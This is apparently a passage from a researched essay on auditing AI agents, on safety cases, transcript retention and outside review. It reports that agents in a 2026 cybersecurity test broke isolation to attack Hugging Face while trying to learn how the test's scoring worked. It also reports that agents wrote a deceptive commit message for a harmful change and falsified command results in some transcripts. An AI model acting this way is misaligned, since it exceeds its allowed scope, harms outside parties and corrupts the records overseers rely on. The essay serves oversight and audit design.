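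OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. The difficulty in the scoring example is simpler, because a safety case that cites a violation rate of 0.9% is only as reliable as the program that calculated it. Someone therefore has to check the program as well as the argument.

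### What investigators learned from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be working in isolation during a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what about 1,200 agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and to about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the raw reasoning that customers don't normally see.

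They used these records to establish that about 700 agents took part in the attack and to trace how some agents assigned work to others. They concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the program would read their transcripts, and much of their behavior makes sense only given that belief.

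The transcripts also showed where agents had mislabeled their own work. One agent proposed a harmful change to a private code repository with an inaccurate commit message that made the change sound harmless. The message alone would have misled a reader, and the one at Ruth's company was also no help to the engineer there.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their data were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that sent each one. They estimate that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and few actions had exact times.

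More worryingly, agents had falsified the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An action log is good evidence only if the agent can't interfere with the part of the system that reports the results of its commands.

The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agent that summarised the harmful code change didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent deliberately lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed it.

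Nobody could question the main model involved or rerun its tasks, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope excluded the company's own investigation, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour.

The investigation is strong evidence for keeping transcripts, but its circumstances were favourable. The attack was easy to notice, so OpenAI knew within days which records mattered, and the transcripts were at most about six weeks old when the investigators finished with them. In the scoring example, nobody would know for eight months that the records were worth keeping.

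### What outside auditors would need

OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the dates they could examine, and agreed with them on seven questions. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. When the company later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. Auditors therefore need a complete list of sessions so that they can choose which ones to examine.

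Outside reviewers also need to be free to publish what they find. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its basic scope and terms, and it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and they praise its openness. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. A forum that depends on a company's invitation has less power than the one Bovens describes.

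A reviewer who receives only documents can do less. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a survey of how staff used the model, partly because the sample was small, and objected that Anthropic had summarised its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had received for the earlier review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic cooperated a lot, but this material is mostly the company's own account of its work.

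Anthropic has since also promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The news agency ANI reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could question Tomas and look up the scoring program's history, but neither they nor the employees could read a session the company had deleted.

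Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which would make outside scrutiny depend less on developers' goodwill. If a laboratory deleted its sessions after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, an annual auditor would find about a twelfth of the year's sessions. For code that trains, tests or monitors models, keeping sessions for at least two years would be more sensible, so that an auditor who finds a problem could also look for it in the previous year's work.

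Reading a random sample of sessions is a poor way to find rare mistakes, even when every session is available. If one change in 100 to evaluation code hides a serious error, an auditor has to examine about 300 changes, and recognise the error, for a 95% chance of finding one. It would be quicker to give the scoring program transcripts that contain known violations, including some very long ones, and check whether it counts them. That test would have shown that the 0 was unreliable without any session record. The auditor could then search the sessions for other programs that agents had repaired in the same way.

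Auditors will have to leave most of the reading to AI. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, or some $300 per transcript, and Anthropic alone runs 30,000 agents at a time. A model from a different developer would at least not be reviewing its own conduct, although different companies' models tend to make similar mistakes. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and investigators would need more than the coding sessions.

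Audits might eventually affect which models companies are allowed to build. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, describes a proposal that developers prove their safeguards adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of capability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not decided the threshold or how a company would pass. If agents write the programs that calculate the results of these checks, an auditor will have to test those programs before relying on a passing result.
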